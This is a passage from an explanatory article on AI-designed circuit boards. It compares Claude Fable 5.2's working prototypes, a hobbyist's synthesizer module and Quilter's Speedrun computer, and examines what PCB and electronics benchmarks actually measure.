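On the voice-assistant hub, Claude started with the USB and Ethernet connections and routed them one pair at a time. Rhodes reports that Claude generally routed fast signals, large currents and noise-sensitive signals first. The critical traces therefore got direct paths, and the slow ones were routed around them. When some connections crossed, Claude redrew their paths.

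This order is better than the old one, which started with the shortest nets, but it requires knowing what each net is for. Claude also specified the routes and spacing of the USB and Ethernet pairs to preserve the signals' timing, whereas Zhang and colleagues' language-model router did not account for pairs.

Quilter's criticism of spatial reasoning had been fair for earlier versions of Claude, which couldn't reliably lay out a board. They sometimes put supporting parts too far from their chips or turned a connector the wrong way round. A connector facing into the board makes the device useless, but a design rule check may well pass it. According to Anthropic, better handling of complicated geometry was the biggest change in Fable 5.2.

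### What the working prototypes leave open

"Without any fixes to their circuitry" is a narrower claim than "worked the first time." It allows for corrections to the firmware or the plastic case, and for any number of revisions before the boards went to the factory. Claude did revise its designs, but it did so on a computer, where changes cost little, and a human designer would have made some revisions too.

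If Anthropic reported every device it tried to build, the result is three successes out of three. The calculation used for the Speedrun boards then rules out success rates below about 37% with 95% confidence. Three different circuits are better evidence than two boards from the same computer, though all three circuits came from one model and the same partners.

The speakerphone has worked through weeks of use. Anthropic doesn't know how long the devices will last or whether they would pass commercial certification. Certification matters especially for the speakerphone because it transmits radio signals, so it has to meet rules for its transmitter as well as limits on stray emissions.

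Diode may also have supplied some of the layout. Ur Rehman describes how, in the earlier collaboration, Claude could add circuit blocks to a new board from Diode's private library. Diode had already used these blocks in real products, and each included a tested piece of layout. If Claude used them in November, people had designed some of the most difficult copper, much as NXP's engineers had placed the parts on Quilter's SOM. Neither Rhodes nor EconoTimes mentions the library in connection with the three devices.

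An independent user soon tried the same model without Diode. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) asked Claude for a synthesizer module that could play several notes at once, with a small display, a filter and a reverb effect. Claude took about thirty minutes, including the software and some pictures of the finished module. Svensson had designed simpler boards before, and each had taken several evenings.

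When the parts arrived, Svensson measured them because the documentation lacked some dimensions, and revised the board slightly as a result. Svensson then ordered five copies from JLCPCB, the inexpensive Chinese manufacturer that Quilter had in mind for its baseboard, and soldered one together. A resistor burned out during a test with a multimeter on the wrong setting. After a repair, the module worked when Svensson powered it up. The project cost about $200.

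Svensson describes the hardware as not particularly advanced. Most of the work happens on a Daisy Seed3, a ready-made module with its own processor, and Claude's board connects it to power, controls and audio outputs. The control knobs are so close together that they are hard to turn, the sort of fault that no electrical check would find. This didn't matter much because Svensson had planned to set them once and leave them.

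### Claude's devices and the Speedrun computer

Claude did much more of the design work than Quilter's software did, but its boards were probably much easier. The table compares who did each task.

| Task | Speedrun computer | Claude's three devices |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | NXP's engineers | People, in a short request |
| Circuit and choice of parts | NXP's engineers | Claude |
| Floor plan | Quilter's engineers; NXP's layout for the SOM | Claude |
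| Placement | Quilter's software on the baseboard; NXP's layout for the SOM | Claude |
| Routing | Quilter's software, with a partly hand-drawn fanout and cleanup by people | Claude |
| Firmware | NXP and Quilter's engineers | Claude |
| Assembly | Sierra Circuits | People, following Claude's instructions |

"Designed by AI" is a reasonable phrase for the speakerphone. Readers had objected to it in January 2026 as a description of Quilter's computer, because that computer's circuit came from NXP. One Slashdot commenter had said that an AI able to do the high-level design, the schematic and the layout would be a game-changer. Ten months later Fable 5.2 did all three, at least for small devices.

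It is unclear exactly how much smaller Claude's devices are than the Speedrun computer, which has 843 parts and eight layers, because Rhodes and EconoTimes give no part or layer counts for them. The devices' functions suggest that they could use much slower signals. A microphone signal with 48,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample is 0.77 million bits per second. USB's 12-million-bit-per-second mode can carry several such signals, and each bit lasts 83 nanoseconds, about 250 times as long as on the Speedrun computer's memory lines.

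The hub is harder because of its Ethernet connection, but even gigabit Ethernet sends only 125 million symbols a second on each of its four pairs, so each symbol lasts 8 nanoseconds. If the hub's processor uses a separate memory chip, the traces between the two would be the hardest part. If the processor sits on a ready-made module, as in Svensson's synthesizer, the module's designers had already laid out those traces.

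Quilter's software was therefore working on a more demanding layout, at least on the SOM, and it needed people to place the parts and do 26.5 hours of cleanup. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that its models could have routed that board. KiCad forum users found in September that models did badly on fast signals and dense chips, which suggests the models would have struggled with it then. Fable 5.2 came out two months later, after a large improvement in geometry, so it might do better.

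Quilter has published the input files for both Speedrun boards, and Svensson has published the synthesizer's design. Anyone could therefore compare the two approaches on equal terms by giving Fable 5.2 the Speedrun baseboard with the same floor plan and giving Quilter's software the synthesizer's schematic. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks test something other than layout, which limits their use in this comparison. Posch's article on the Astra video reported that Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, on a benchmark called EEBench. That was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Astra was cheaper and faster. Readers could easily mistake the score for a grade of Astra's board design.

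EEBench gives a model 13 tasks in analog and digital circuit design and simulates the results, but it doesn't test board layout. Technical performance counts for 65% of the score, and the other 35% depends on the cost of the parts compared with a reference list. A model that scored 80% on performance and 49% on cost would therefore get about 69.3%, and so would one that scored 60% on performance and 87% on cost, though most engineers would prefer the first.

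The benchmark also has too few tasks and too wide a margin of error to separate models that are only a few points apart. Its maker, atopile, sells a way for AI agents to design KiCad boards in code. Quilter noted that the benchmark's finding, that models are better at electronics than at operating design software, suits atopile's product. The finding could still be right, and Diode came to a similar conclusion when it built Zener. The scores date from early September 2026, before Fable 5.2.

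PCB-Bench tests models on layout, mostly through questions. According to the *PCB Bench* project page, it has about 3,700 text questions, about 500 problems that combine text and images, and material from 174 real board projects. A model might have to identify a component in a picture or follow a trace. Answering such questions is useful for reviewing a board, but producing one is a different skill.

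*EDA Bench*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests more directly whether a model's board would do its electrical job. A model can produce a board project that looks plausible, or at least opens without errors, and still doesn't work. The 35 tasks are based on public open-hardware projects, some as simple as an adapter that brings a connector's pins out to a row of holes. The model searches datasheets, chooses parts and edits a KiCad project. Automatic tests then examine how the board would behave at its electrical connections.

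The researchers also tested the grading. The correct reference designs all scored 100%, and versions with deliberate structural faults scored no more than 15%. The best AI agent, which could search the web, scored 4.58%. It built 21 of the 35 projects but failed most of the functional tests.

That looks very different from three working devices out of three, probably in part because the models were older than Fable 5.2. The tasks also differ in how much freedom they allow. An agent in EDA Bench has to reproduce the behaviour of a particular board. If it swaps two pins on a connector, for example, the board no longer matches the original and could fail, though the same swap would be harmless in a new product. Claude could choose any circuit that met a short request, including one that was easy to lay out. Engineers have that freedom when they start a new product, but not when a board has to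 fit an existing machine.

PCBWorld, the environment by Song, Bae and colleagues, compares learned routing programs with rule-based ones and does not cover placement. A good result there would therefore be relevant to the Speedrun SOM but only slightly to the baseboard.

Anthropic's internal PCB Gym is the closest of these tests to the job that Quilter automates, because it covers both placement and routing. EconoTimes reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69% on it, up from 25% for the earlier Fable 5. The size of the increase is consistent with Anthropic's description of what had changed. The 69% could be the share of boards that the model finished correctly or an average of partial scores, and the history of completion rates shows that these can differ widely.

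EconoTimes also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on BenchCAD 2.1, nearly double Fable 5.1's score. Astra's 95.9% isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's score. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at 84.3% on BenchCAD, about twice its implied score on version 2.1, so the two companies must have used tests of different difficulty or scored them differently.
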